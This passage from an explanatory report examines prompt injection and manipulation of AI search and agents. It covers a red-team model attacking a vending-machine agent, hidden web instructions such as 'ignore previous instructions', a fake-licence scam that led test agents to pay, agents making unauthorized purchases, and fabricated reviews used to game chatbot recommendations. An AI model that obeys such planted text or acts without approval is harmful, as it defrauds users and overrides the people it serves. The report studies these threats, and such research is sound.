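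OpenAI does not release GPT-Red, so a manipulator would have to use an ordinary model. In a test of ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent, GPT-5.5 with suitable prompts succeeded at fewer tasks than GPT-Red and needed more text.

### What an obeyed instruction can cause

If an agent obeys a hidden instruction, that instruction can affect anything the agent's tools can reach. Agents built into browsers commonly have tools to fetch pages, read files, consult the browsing history and send requests to websites, according to Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026). Browsers normally stop one website from reading a user's data on another, but an agent with access to both can send data from one to the other without the user clicking anything. For example, it can read a private message and put the contents into the address of a page it then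 requests.

An agent that sends email can leak information to an outsider or pass the injection to other people's agents, as in the 2023 demonstration. An agent that writes or installs software can do harm that outlasts the conversation. In some of Gray Swan's scenarios, a coding agent had to fix a bug, and planted text contained instructions to add a backdoor, a hidden way into the finished program that would remain even if the web page were removed.

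After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red attacked a live AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item worth more than $100 and offered it for $0.50 too, and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses, and testing of new safeguards began.

Agents sometimes take unauthorized actions even when no one is attacking them. OpenAI gave its models office tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing options, and recorded unauthorized transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests for GPT-5.6 Sol and 6.8% for GPT-6 Astra. When the models also received rules on when to ask the user for approval, which is the default in OpenAI's products, the rates fell to 7.4% and 4.3%. OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke mistakes, so ordinary use should produce fewer. But models don't always ask before buying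 something, so a planted instruction to make a purchase may not have to override that safeguard.

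## How common are hidden instructions on the live web?

About eight in every million web pages contain an explicit instruction to AI readers, according to the largest published count. Most of these instructions tell the AI to produce nonsense or to leave the site's content alone. Attempts to promote a product or website are much rarer, and nobody has documented a case where one of these pages was used to steal from a real user.

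### A search of 1.2 billion pages

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). The pages made up about half of the October 2025 collection of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The team took phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" from research papers and security reports, then swapped in alternative words to produce 3,963 variants to search for.

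The same phrases also appear in tutorials and news stories about prompt injection, so the team had to check the matches. It accepted any match in a server's response headers as genuine, because such a phrase has no ordinary use there. Two reviewers sorted the other matches into groups with similar wording and placement, labelled the groups, and examined unclear cases one by one. Of 27,860 matches in Common Crawl, 12,075 were real instructions to AI systems. They were on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, which gives a rate of

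9,676 ÷ 1,200,000,000 ≈ 0.000008

or about eight pages per million. The rate for hosts is about 11 per million.

ChatGPT consulted an average of 26 pages per question in Chen and Koudas's data. If those pages were a random sample of the archive, about one question in 4,800 would bring up a page with an injection. Agents don't read random pages, though. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates among the 10,000 most popular websites, which should reduce most users' exposure. But a manipulator can target one particular search, and the few people who make it would face a much higher risk.

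The team also collected examples through Censys and Shodan, two services that scan internet-connected servers. This brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. The team searched these services only for pages that matched its phrases, so the extra examples add variety but don't help estimate how common hidden instructions are.

### Mostly nonsense and protest

The reviewers sorted all 15,387 instructions by apparent purpose. The rows add up to more than the total because one instruction can have several purposes.

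| Purpose | Instructions | Hosts | Typical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 | Return random numbers |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not train on this text |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 | Include a certain phrase in your reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Drop your task and do something else |
| Manipulate reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Recommend this product |
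| Extract data | 13 | 10 | Reveal your standing instructions |

Reputation manipulation is the category closest to the shopping attacks in earlier sections. It includes 1,040 instructions to promote a product or content, 502 demands for a positive review, 48 attempts to help a job candidate and 542 demands that the model cite the page. All but one of the citation demands seem to come from a single website, which calls each of its pages the authoritative source on its topic. The category covers 1,257 pages. Even if all of them came from Common Crawl, the rate would be only about one page per million.

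The wording is repetitive. Khodayari and colleagues reduced the instructions to 363 templates, 54 of which account for 95% of cases. The most common one, which asks for random numbers, appears 3,504 times on 373 hosts. Another, which tells the model to repeat a fixed string forever, appears on 1,018 hosts. Almost the same number, 1,017, have an instruction in a response header named X-LLM, which suggests that these are the same servers. If so, half of all the hosts in the study have the same text in the same header, and a single operator or software package could be responsible.

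The team also reports that 99% of the instructions try to replace the model's current task. The figure is high partly because many of the team's search phrases were orders to ignore earlier instructions.

In the Common Crawl data, site operators placed 81% of the instructions themselves. Another 18% were in material that other people had supplied, such as job advertisements, and fewer than 2% were in comments and similar user posts. Planting an instruction in someone else's discussion thread therefore seems uncommon, at least on the sites the archive covers.

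Many of these instructions have been online for a long time. The team looked up older copies of the pages in the Internet Archive, and 66% of those from a year earlier already contained an injection. This figure covers only instructions that survived, so it doesn't show how long a new one is likely to last. When the team reloaded the pages that had instructions in ordinary page elements in January 2026, about a third of those instructions were missing. Some job listings had closed, for example, and some sites may have shown the team's automated browser a different page.

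### Owners who want AI systems to stay away

In *Consent, LLM scrapers, and poisoning the well*, Bailey explains why someone would put hidden instructions on a personal website. Bailey had learned that OpenAI had collected the site's posts without permission. Site owners normally use robots.txt, a file that asks crawlers not to collect certain pages, but Bailey considers it ineffective because crawlers can ignore it and some do. Bailey instead ended every post with a hidden order to print the word "cabbage" one hundred thousand times, which was meant to cost AI companies money. Bailey hid the order from screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind visitors, and was not sure it would work against AI companies.

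Other site owners copied the idea. Go Make Things' *Poisoning the AI well* credits Bailey and describes adding a hidden instruction to every page of the site that asks for a sea shanty. Copying like this could explain much of the repetition in the web-wide data. Sewani instead interprets shared templates as a sign of organized tooling in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, a report from the security company Forcepoint. But Khodayari and colleagues found no evidence of coordination in their much larger collection.

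Unit 42 lists the page on Bailey's site, alongside scam and phishing sites, among its "indicators of compromise", a security term for traces of an attack. By then the order was for five million cabbages. Khodayari and colleagues print the same sentence as an example of system disruption, which they class as offensive. Many of the 8,894 cases in that category could likewise be protests by people guarding their own writing, since it's often impossible to tell the motive from the text alone.

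Some defensive instructions are meant to expose AI visitors instead of stopping them. One job advertisement includes an instruction for AI assistants to begin any application with "I AM A BOT", so the employer can spot automated applicants. Another 598 instructions are honeypots, most of which direct an agent to request a particular address. The request shows the site's owner that an AI has read the page and obeyed. Google found a more hostile version, which sends AI readers to a page that loads endless text.

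Protective instructions appear on 1,795 hosts and reputation manipulation on 139. About a thousand of the protective hosts probably share one header, but even without them the protective group would be more than five times as large as the reputation group. Protective instructions can still harm ordinary users, because they apply equally to a company's scraper and to an assistant that a reader has asked to summarize a page.

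### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether these instructions work by asking 13 models to summarize 100 pages, each containing a different instruction chosen at random. Every model received every page in four formats: plain text, the page's code, the full server response with its headers, and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it. The researchers read all 5,200 answers and found that the models followed the planted instruction in 81 of them, or 1.6%.

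Models obeyed the hidden instructions in 3.9% of trials with plain text, 1.1% with code or snapshots, and 0.2% with full server responses. The highest rate was 8%, or about 24 of 300 trials, for three small open models reading plain text. According to the team, the format matters because code and snapshots keep clues that a passage is hidden, while in plain text it looks like any other sentence.

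Part of the difference arose because page code and full server responses are long, and some models could not accept that much input. Errors occurred in 20% of the trials with code and 26% of those with full responses, and a model that fails to produce a summary can't follow hidden instructions.

The plain-text rate could also understate how often models obey hidden instructions. Converting a page to plain text removes its headers and usually its comments, so some of those trials may have contained no instruction.

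The two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, followed the injected instruction in 5 of 800 trials and pointed it out in about a quarter. In six cases across all the models, the answer pointed out the injected instruction but still followed it, for example by switching to German.

Most instructions on the live web are fixed, unlike those in Gray Swan's competition, and many use stock phrases that developers have known about for years. The trials measured only summaries, so they don't show whether an agent with tools would have deleted a file or made a payment.

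### Is the number growing?

In April 2026, Google published the results of a similar search of Common Crawl, whose monthly collections contain 2 to 3 billion pages. Its researchers searched for common phrases, used Gemini to judge whether each passage fitted the rest of the page, and checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were educational material about prompt injection. The genuine cases included jokes, requests to add useful context to AI summaries, self-promotion, and attempts to keep agents out.

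A few instructions were meant to steal data or delete files. Most of these looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and Google saw little sign of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025. One promotional instruction was more elaborate, and an automated search-optimization suite had apparently generated it. A commercial tool that adds injections to its customers' pages could spread them quickly, but Google gives only this example.

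Google reported that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This is the best available evidence of growth, but Google did not publish the number of cases, so the rise could be from only 25 to 33. Google uses "malicious" to mean data theft and destruction, so the figure does not show whether promotional injections are becoming more common.

A later scan found very few injections in HTTP response headers. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, examined the headers of 217 million pages from Common Crawl's September 2026 collection. Andrews did the scan for Signals Corps, which sells security software for AI agents. Headers addressed to AI systems came from 7,959 sites, but almost all of them pointed to another resource. Only 30 sites sent injection attempts, and 22 of those were pranks. Khodayari and colleagues had found header injections on more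 than 1,600 hosts, but most of those hosts came from Censys and Shodan. The two studies used different methods and samples, so the difference doesn't show a decline.

Andrews also tested three Claude models with specially written headers. The models noticed the headers but did not act on them by default. When the user had asked them to follow the site's directions, they complied in seven of nine runs. A user could make that request without realizing that the directions might include text that visitors can't see.

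Many of the harmless headers point to llms.txt, a file that summarizes a website for language models. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) covers 584,107 of these files. A phrase search flagged ten as classic prompt injections, but when all ten were read, only four were genuine. These included an instruction for the model to become a catgirl and another for it to bark like a dog.

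The same analysis found 102 files with promotional instructions, such as to always recommend the company's product or never mention its competitors. These were about 25 times as common as the genuine classic injections, and they would matter more to a shopper. An instruction to recommend a product doesn't need to include a phrase like "ignore previous instructions", so a search for the classic phrases could easily miss it.

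### Cases from security companies

Several security companies have published individual cases that sound more alarming than the web-wide counts. These companies sell protection against such attacks, and they choose cases that look dangerous. Their reports help show what people attempt, but they are poor evidence of how often anyone succeeds.

Unit 42 describes a scam advertisement for military-style glasses, with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. Its author had labelled the different methods in the code, which suggests a deliberate effort to get past any filters the reviewer used. Unit 42 first reported the case in December 2025 and knows of no confirmed success against a deployed ad-checking system.

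Unit 42's twelve other cases include a fake betting site that describes itself as the official one, a spa that demands only positive reviews, and pages that tell agents to make a donation or send $5,000 through PayPal. Unit 42 grades severity by the harm an instruction would do if an agent obeyed it, so a hidden "delete your database" comment counts as critical no matter how unlikely it is to work. The most common aim in its data was irrelevant output, at 28.6%. The company gives no total, so readers cannot use its percentages to calculate how common hidden instructions are on the web.

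Sewani attributes all ten of Forcepoint's cases to attackers. That label may fit the $5,000 PayPal request, which comes from a website also on Unit 42's list, but it fits some of the others less well. One page invokes copyright to stop AI systems from answering questions about it and suggests a poem about corn instead. On another, a blogger asks AI summaries to credit the author by name and to use the word "cows" repeatedly. A third tells the AI not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking puzzle. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compared the Google and Forcepoint reports and noted that neither had found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

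#### Two scams aimed at agents

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* contains the clearest evidence of organized fraud. One website posed as documentation for a Python library. Its operator filled the page with terms that programmers or their agents might search for when an installation failed. In hidden text and structured data, the operator claimed that a $3 developer licence would fix a particular error. The page offered payment by card or cryptocurrency, and people who opened it saw the same payment options, so the scam could work on them as well as on agents.

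This scam combines several methods from earlier sections. The keywords help with retrieval, the licence requirement is fabricated evidence, and the hidden text presents the payment as a normal step in the user's task. Zscaler traced it to a GitHub account with ten repositories that link to similar websites. One of those websites, a running-shoe page, also appears among Unit 42's cases, so adding up the companies' lists would count some operations twice.

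The other website imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. It contained hidden instructions for models to rank it first for searches such as "DeBank Login" and to treat it as the authoritative source.

Zscaler tested both sites on agents built with 26 models. In the licence scam, four models made the payment: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No model accepted the fake DeBank site when the real one was included. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it was shown with other web pages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was shown alone.

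The test agent made these payments in a closed test environment with no real money and had no spending limit, though Zscaler calls the results "measurable real-world impact". The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received real payments, but they were larger than the amount this page requested, and Zscaler thinks they may have come from earlier scams.

Some of these qualifications disappeared as the story spread. The news report *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) makes clear that Zscaler ran the tests itself, in a sandbox. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its AI incident database, states that the campaigns caused financial losses, but Zscaler's report documents none.

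### What these searches miss

All the large scans drew mainly or entirely on Common Crawl, so they share its gaps. The archive leaves out most social media because its crawler skips pages that require a login or block crawlers. Google notes that people have seen prompt injections on social media and plans a separate study. Private messages and emails are also missing, although an agent with access to someone's accounts will read them.

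Another limit is that a phrase search finds only the phrases on its list. The list used by Khodayari and colleagues can miss instructions in languages other than English, even though the archive includes text in those languages. About a quarter of the llms.txt files that Common Crawl analysed were not in English. A search can also miss commands in encoded text, lookalike letters or images. The scam advertisement for glasses used encoding and lookalike letters, so the authors who try hardest to hide their instructions may be the hardest to count.

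Some sites may show an instruction only to certain AI visitors, for example by giving Common Crawl's crawler a normal page and a shopping agent the injection. Andrews found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether the visitor was an AI bot, and 136 of them had classified the crawler as one. These sites already had the means to show AI bots different content, though they were not necessarily doing so. The scans can catch cruder versions of this trick, in which a site shows its injection to every bot, including the crawler.

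For these reasons, Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound, and nobody knows how far the true number exceeds it. The count also leaves out fabricated evidence, because an invented star rating, for example, contains no suspicious phrase.

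## What does machine authorship add?

People were writing fake reviews and spam pages long before language models existed, but machine authorship could help manipulators in three ways. It could make pages cheap enough for a single seller to publish thousands. Software could revise each page until it works on the model that will read it. AI readers might also favour machine-written text regardless of its content. The evidence for the first two is good, but the third appears in only some systems.

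### How much of the web AI writes

Estimates of the share of web pages containing AI-generated text range from a tenth to a half, mainly because they count different pages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI had written or edited text on about 24% of web pages in August 2026. The share was 33% for pages entirely in English and 17% for pages with no English. The study sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl collections, starting in 2019.

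In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English pages collected in July 2026. Many of those pages are older than ChatGPT. Among pages with a publication date after its release in November 2022, the share was 35%, though only 10% to 15% of pages have a date that software can read.

The highest estimate covers only new articles. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* puts the AI-written share at 50% of English articles published in early 2026. Graphite advises companies on their visibility in AI search, according to Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026).

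All these figures rely on detectors, which flag some human pages and miss some AI pages. Suppose a detector flags a share *f* of all pages, catches a share *s* of the AI pages and wrongly flags a share *a* of the human ones. The true AI share θ then follows:

*f* = *s*θ + *a*(1 − θ), so θ = (*f* − *a*) ÷ (*s* − *a*)

Visokay and colleagues' correction follows the same logic, but they combined two detectors and let the error rates vary by page type. Their main detector, Open Pangram, wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, when AI text was rare. It caught about 72% of fully AI-written English text in a benchmark. At those rates, if a detector flags 25% of pages, the true share is about 30%. The estimate for other languages is less reliable because the detector caught only 36% of the AI text in a multilingual benchmark.

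Bestvater and colleagues used the same detector but did not correct for its errors. According to the Pew Research Center's methodology for the study, the detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. If it also missed 28% of AI text, the corrected share would be about 13%, still far below 33%. The rest of the gap probably comes from how the teams set up the detector and which pages they counted. For instance, Visokay and colleagues removed menus and similar material, then excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters left.

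The studies also differ on the trend. Graphite found that the AI-written share of new articles has been flat since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues found that the share of all pages has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 in the two years before. The share of all pages can keep rising while the share of new articles stays flat, because new pages accumulate. The acceleration is harder to explain this way, and may come from pages that aren't articles, such as product listings.

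None of these studies measured manipulation. AI text was most common on the sites with the fewest important links, at 27.5% of pages, compared with 11.6% on the best-connected sites. The less-connected group might include many spam sites, but it also includes the sites of a German hair salon and a Louisville dog-walking service, which may just have wanted help with their websites.

### What AI search cites

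AI-written pages make up a smaller share of what AI search cites than of what people publish. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four AI search services 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, then ran a detector on 19,154 of the cited pages. The detector classified about 16% as AI-written. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

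These are probably underestimates. The detector, a commercial version of Pangram, made no mistakes on 200 human texts, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as AI-written. If it missed the same share of the cited pages, the true figure would be about 23% (16% ÷ 0.69). Pangram missed only 1.4% of the articles that Graphite generated to test it. The miss rates may differ because publishers edit their AI articles in ways that Graphite's test did not include, or because people wrote some of the 105. If the 31% miss rate is right, Graphite's 50% is too low as well.

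An earlier study, Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, used data from 2025. Its detector classified 18% of the articles that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited as AI-written, compared with 14% of those on the first two pages of Google's results and only 7% of those ranked first. The detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of human-written articles, so the true shares may be a few points lower.

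Publishing more pages has therefore not brought a matching share of citations, partly because search engines also return pages from before ChatGPT. Another reason may be that they favour well-connected sites, which have less AI text. Graphite suspects that AI's share of new articles stopped growing because publishers noticed the poor results.

However, *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries* (Kakimov, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that Google's AI search summaries for questions on subjects such as health and money cited AI-written pages more often than human-written ones, even at the same search rank. Most of the difference came from cited pages that were not among the retrieved results, so it is unclear how much the authorship itself mattered.

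### The cost of a thousand pages

Suppose a seller wants a thousand different pages of 800 words, each written for one question. A page of that length is about 1,100 tokens. The model also reads 10,000 tokens of existing search results, so that the page fits its subject. Prices differ between models, so this example assumes $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written:

10,000 × $0.000003 + 1,100 × $0.000015 ≈ $0.047 per page

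The thousand pages cost about $47, or roughly five cents each. Jin and colleagues also spent a few cents per product, including several rounds of testing.

Graphite puts the price of a human-written article at "hundreds of dollars". At $200 each, a thousand articles would cost $200,000, more than 4,000 times as much as using the model. Even a writer who charged $10 a page would cost about 200 times as much as the model. The model would still be much cheaper if the assumed prices were wrong by a factor of ten.

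A large company could pay human writers the $200,000 to match this scale, but a small tour operator could run a campaign only at the lower price.

But writing is only part of the cost. Someone may also have to edit the pages, as Chen and colleagues' reviewers did. If a reviewer earning $20 an hour spent five minutes on each page, editing a thousand pages would cost about $1,700, or 35 times as much as generating them with the model. The seller also needs websites or accounts that search engines trust. Axios reports that companies pay large numbers of Reddit users to post about their products, which suggests that credible accounts are scarcer than text.

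### Revision against the target

The simplest way to produce many pages is to fill in a template, which doesn't require a language model. Khodayari and colleagues found 1,463 hidden instructions for an AI to tell a story, all on just two websites and differing only in the story's topic. A short script could have inserted the topics.

A template fails when the right wording depends on what competing pages say. In Caville and colleagues' study, for example, a wildlife tour operator came first with invented review scores modelled on those on its rivals' pages that day. Nobody could have put those scores in a template beforehand.

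Feedback also helped Nimase and colleagues' attacker model, which gained more than three times as much when it could test and revise its text as when it wrote a single addition without seeing any results.

Matching the style to the model seems to matter less. In Jin and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o and Claude 4 responded more to step-by-step arguments, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 responded more to reviews. But for home and kitchen products, the two styles were within two percentage points of each other on GPT-4o, Claude 4 and Grok 3, so a seller who always used reviews would have lost little.

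People can also revise their text by testing it against a target model. Gray Swan's contestants, for example, averaged almost 600 attempts each. Software can do this for a whole catalogue, so a person doesn't have to repeat the work for each new product or question. The software needs access to the target model or one that behaves like it.

### Do search systems prefer machine-written text?

If search systems favoured machine-written pages, a manipulator would gain an advantage before any model read them. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) reported such a preference in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* and named it source bias. They studied neural retrievers, which turn questions and passages into lists of numbers to find close matches in meaning.

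Researchers took two collections of human-written passages, one for checking scientific claims and one for answering questions using Wikipedia. They asked a language model to rewrite every passage without changing its meaning, then searched the originals and rewrites together. The retrievers tended to rank the rewrites above the originals. This bias was stronger in re-rankers, the systems that reorder the first results.

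Better writing doesn't easily explain the preference for the rewrites, because results were similar when the originals and rewrites were searched separately. One retriever, Contriever, put a relevant passage first for 54.0% of scientific claims with the originals and 55.7% with the rewrites. The preference became clear only when both versions were searched together.

Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the result and then looked for its cause. They compared how often the top result was a relevant human passage (*H*) and how often it was a relevant machine rewrite (*M*):

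Relative difference = (*H* − *M*) ÷ [(*H* + *M*) ÷ 2] × 100%

A negative number means the system favours machine text. For example, a retriever called ANCE put the human version first for 15.3% of scientific claims and the machine rewrite first for 24.7%, a relative difference of −47%. The formula printed in the paper omits the division by 2, but the reported numbers include it.

Most retrievers train in two stages, first on large amounts of unlabelled text and then on questions for which people have marked the relevant passages. Xion and Nejdl tested two systems before and after the second stage.

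| Retriever | Labelled training | Scientific claims | Wikipedia questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Before | +19.9% | +17.7% |
| Contriever | After | −25.5% | −22.6% |
| E5 | Before | −117.2% | +51.0% |
| E5 | After | −22.7% | −29.4% |

Before they were trained on labelled data, Contriever favoured human text, and E5 favoured human or machine text depending on the collection. After that training, both favoured machine text on both collections. Xion and Nejdl conclude that the training creates the bias, so it is not inherent to neural retrievers.

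It is less clear what the retrievers learn to prefer. Dai and colleagues found that machine text is more focused and has lower perplexity (it is easier to predict). Wang, Dai and colleagues, in *Perplexity Trap*, argue that retrievers overrate such text. But when Xion and Nejdl measured perplexity with the trained retrievers themselves, it matched relevance about as often as expected by chance. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) instead proposes that the labelled examples teach retrievers to rely on surface features that machine text happens to share.

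The practical effect on search agents may be small. Xion and Nejdl reran three systems from the original study, and the differences shrank to between 2% and 14% when they scored the top five results instead of only the first. An agent that reads ten results would often receive both the original text and its rewrite. The rewrites came from Llama 2, a 2023 model. Real pages are rarely ranked against paraphrases of themselves, and commercial search engines use many signals besides the text.

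### Do models prefer it when they choose?

A separate experiment asked models to choose between a human-written and a machine-written description of the same thing. The figures here come from *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), a draft of the study published in PNAS as *AI-AI bias* (2025).

The team took 109 products from a shopping website. GPT-4 reduced each human description to a plain list of features, and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a new description from the list. Another model then recommended one of the two. It saw each pair in both orders, because some models strongly favoured whichever option came first. The team ran a similar test with the abstracts of 100 scientific papers, and asked research assistants to choose without knowing who had written each version.

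The table shows how often each chooser picked the machine version.

| Chooser | Products, by GPT-3.5 | Products, by GPT-4 | Abstracts, by GPT-3.5 | Abstracts, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74% | 89% | 52% | 70% |
| GPT-4 | 62% | 88% | 60% | 77% |
| Llama 3 70B | 64% | 89% | 54% | 82% |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 52% | 53% | 50% | 52% |
| Research assistants | 29% | 28% | 46% | 60% |

The machine descriptions may have been better, which could explain most of the result for abstracts. The assistants could also answer that they had no preference. Excluding those answers, they chose GPT-4's abstracts 65% of the time, close to GPT-3.5's 70%. Laurito and colleagues accept that the abstracts are inconclusive.

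The objection is much weaker for products, where people preferred the human version and most models preferred the machine one. Sales talk doesn't explain the gap either, because GPT-4 still chose its own descriptions 87% of the time when the prompt no longer asked for a description that would attract buyers. The models may have noticed some sign of quality that people missed, but Laurito and colleagues think a bias is more likely. They describe the human comparison as preliminary, with a small sample. The PNAS version added movie summaries and found the same pattern, according to Search Engine Journal.

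Machine rewriting would help a manipulator whether the cause is bias or quality. But it did little for retail products in Puerto and colleagues' tests, where models ranked different products. In Laurito and colleagues' study, models chose between two descriptions of the same product, which differed in little but style. Machine style may therefore matter mainly when the options are otherwise similar. Nobody has tested this directly, and the models in both studies are old.

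Models may also prefer their own writing to that of other models. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that models preferred résumés they had written themselves, even with content quality controlled, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025). The bias against human-written résumés ranged from 68% to 88% across models.

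If models also prefer their own writing on product pages, sellers would do best to write with the model their customers use. This preference could explain some of the 80% success rate that Jin and colleagues found, because in their main tests the model that ranked the products had also written and revised the promotional text. It could explain some of the drop in success when they moved reviews from GPT-4o to other models, too.

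### What each method gains

Cheap writing is most useful for fabricating evidence, because that requires pages that differ from one another. In Chen and colleagues' tests, extra copies of one page had almost no additional effect. At the prices assumed above, a model could write the seven pages of one of Ye and colleagues' fake networks for about 33 cents, while a person paid $200 a page would charge $1,400.

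Luo and Chen's experiment comes closest to measuring the effect of machine authorship. On average, fully machine-written reviews fooled models about twice as often as real pages with a changed brand name. This was probably partly because the reviews were entirely about the product, and a person could also have written such reviews. Some fabricated evidence takes hardly any writing, such as the roughly 13 words that Zhang and colleagues added to a snippet.

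A seller needs only one good text per product to manipulate rankings, so revising a text helps more than writing many. Software's advantage is that it can produce such a text for every product in a shop.

For ordinary GEO, publishing more articles helps a seller cover the many queries an agent might write. The Sohu experiment suggests diminishing returns, since 20 times as many articles brought only about five times as many citations.

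Hidden instructions have gained the least from machine authorship so far. Most known examples are copies of 54 templates, though the automated search-optimization suite that Google found is an exception. A one-line instruction takes almost no effort to write by hand. Having a model revise the instructions could help much more, as OpenAI's unreleased GPT-Red showed. Phrase searches may also overstate the share of instructions that come from templates, because they would tend to miss those that a model reworded for each page.

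## Who sells AI-search manipulation, and what forbids it?

Companies in China openly sell places in AI answers, and some write false reviews and rankings to get their clients into those answers. Elsewhere, ordinary businesses publish lists in which they rank themselves first, or try to plant recommendations in the memory of people's AI assistants. Reporters have shown that fabricated articles can change what some chatbots recommend, but there is much less evidence for the guarantees sellers offer. Laws against false advertising already cover much of this trade. Chinese regulators have fined at least two sellers 50,000 yuan (about $7,200) each.

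### The Apollo-9 wristband

Every March 15, the state broadcaster China Central Television (CCTV) airs a program that exposes companies for cheating consumers, and one segment in 2026 covered sellers of GEO. A manager surnamed Wang told reporters that his company had served more than 200 clients in a year and could get them into the top three on any AI platform, according to City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI* (2026). The company did this by publishing promotional articles where AI systems would find them. CCTV's own text, which appears in 环球网's *3·15晚会曝光!有人向AI“投毒”,你搜索的答案可能是广告*, also quotes Wang as saying that the company has to keep publishing because the systems change every week, and it describes a demonstration in detail.

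An industry insider bought a program called Liqing GEO from an online shop and invented a fitness wristband, the Apollo-9. The insider typed in its supposed features, and the program wrote more than ten articles about it, with made-up customer feedback and a rating that ranked the wristband first in its industry. The program then opened publishing accounts that the insider had prepared, filled in the titles, text and pictures, and posted two of the articles.

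Two hours later, the insider asked a chatbot about the Apollo-9. Relying on one of the new articles, the chatbot praised the product's "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black hole-level battery life", and recommended it for older people and health enthusiasts. The test was easy because the question named a product that appeared only in those articles.

In a second, harder test, the insider used the program to publish eight expert reviews, two industry rankings and one user review, all fabricated. The insider then asked for a smart health wristband without naming one, and two chatbots listed the Apollo-9 near the top. Publishing the material took three days, although Luo and Chen's summary of the broadcast suggests the process took hours.

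The broadcast did not name the chatbots, as TechRepublic's *China Probe* points out. CCTV's text also omits how many chatbots the insider tried and how many times the insider asked. The demonstration therefore shows that an invented product can displace real ones, but not how reliably.

Liqing's operator, surnamed Li, told CCTV that businesses want to plant false information about themselves or their rivals but hope nobody else does. Li also said that websites that used to earn little now publish hundreds of articles a day for GEO sellers, charging tens of yuan for each.

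A month earlier, 浙江法治报's *GEO“口碑”两极 AI搜索遭遇信任危机* (2026) had described a reporter's test of the same method, using a smart cup whose name sounds like "all fake" in Chinese. Several chatbots recommended the cup within hours, and false reference prices appeared in its listing.

### After the broadcast

The next day, China's market regulator promised enforcement against violations shown on the program, which also covered matters such as food safety (Zhang, 2026, *Chinese Watchdogs Vow to Crack Down on Consumer Rights Breaches*). At the end of April, the internet regulator began a broader four-month campaign against AI-generated disinformation and low-quality content (Xinhua, 2026, *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production*). Some AI companies also have their own defenses. *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (Caixin Global, 2026), an AI-written digest of a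 longer article, mentions several layers of filtering in Tencent's Yuanbao and an experimental fact-checking feature in Alibaba's Qwen.

The trade continued. In June, 北京青年报's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), an investigation by a Beijing newspaper, found that the exposé had made more people aware of the service. Sellers used to describe the service as influencing a model's answers, but by then they more often called it "source management" or a way to get a more accurate picture of the brand in AI models.

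Chatbots now correctly describe the Apollo-9 as a fake. The blogger aritang attributes this to the news coverage, which became the main source on the subject, rather than to better detection of false articles. According to the same blog, a video creator successfully repeated the trick with a different product the day after the broadcast.

### A hot dog contest that never happened

In early 2026, BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain published a page on a personal website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. The page ranked Germain first and cited a South Dakota contest that never took place. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that within 24 hours, ChatGPT, the Gemini app and the AI summaries in Google Search were repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude was not.

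Almost nobody searches for this subject, so the page had little competition. A seller of air purifiers would face thousands of existing pages.

In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain recounts that Google and OpenAI said they already knew about the problem and were working on it. When Gizmodo checked later, Google's summary said that no technology journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating. ChatGPT first produced a hypothetical list of other journalists and, when pressed, called Germain's title fake.

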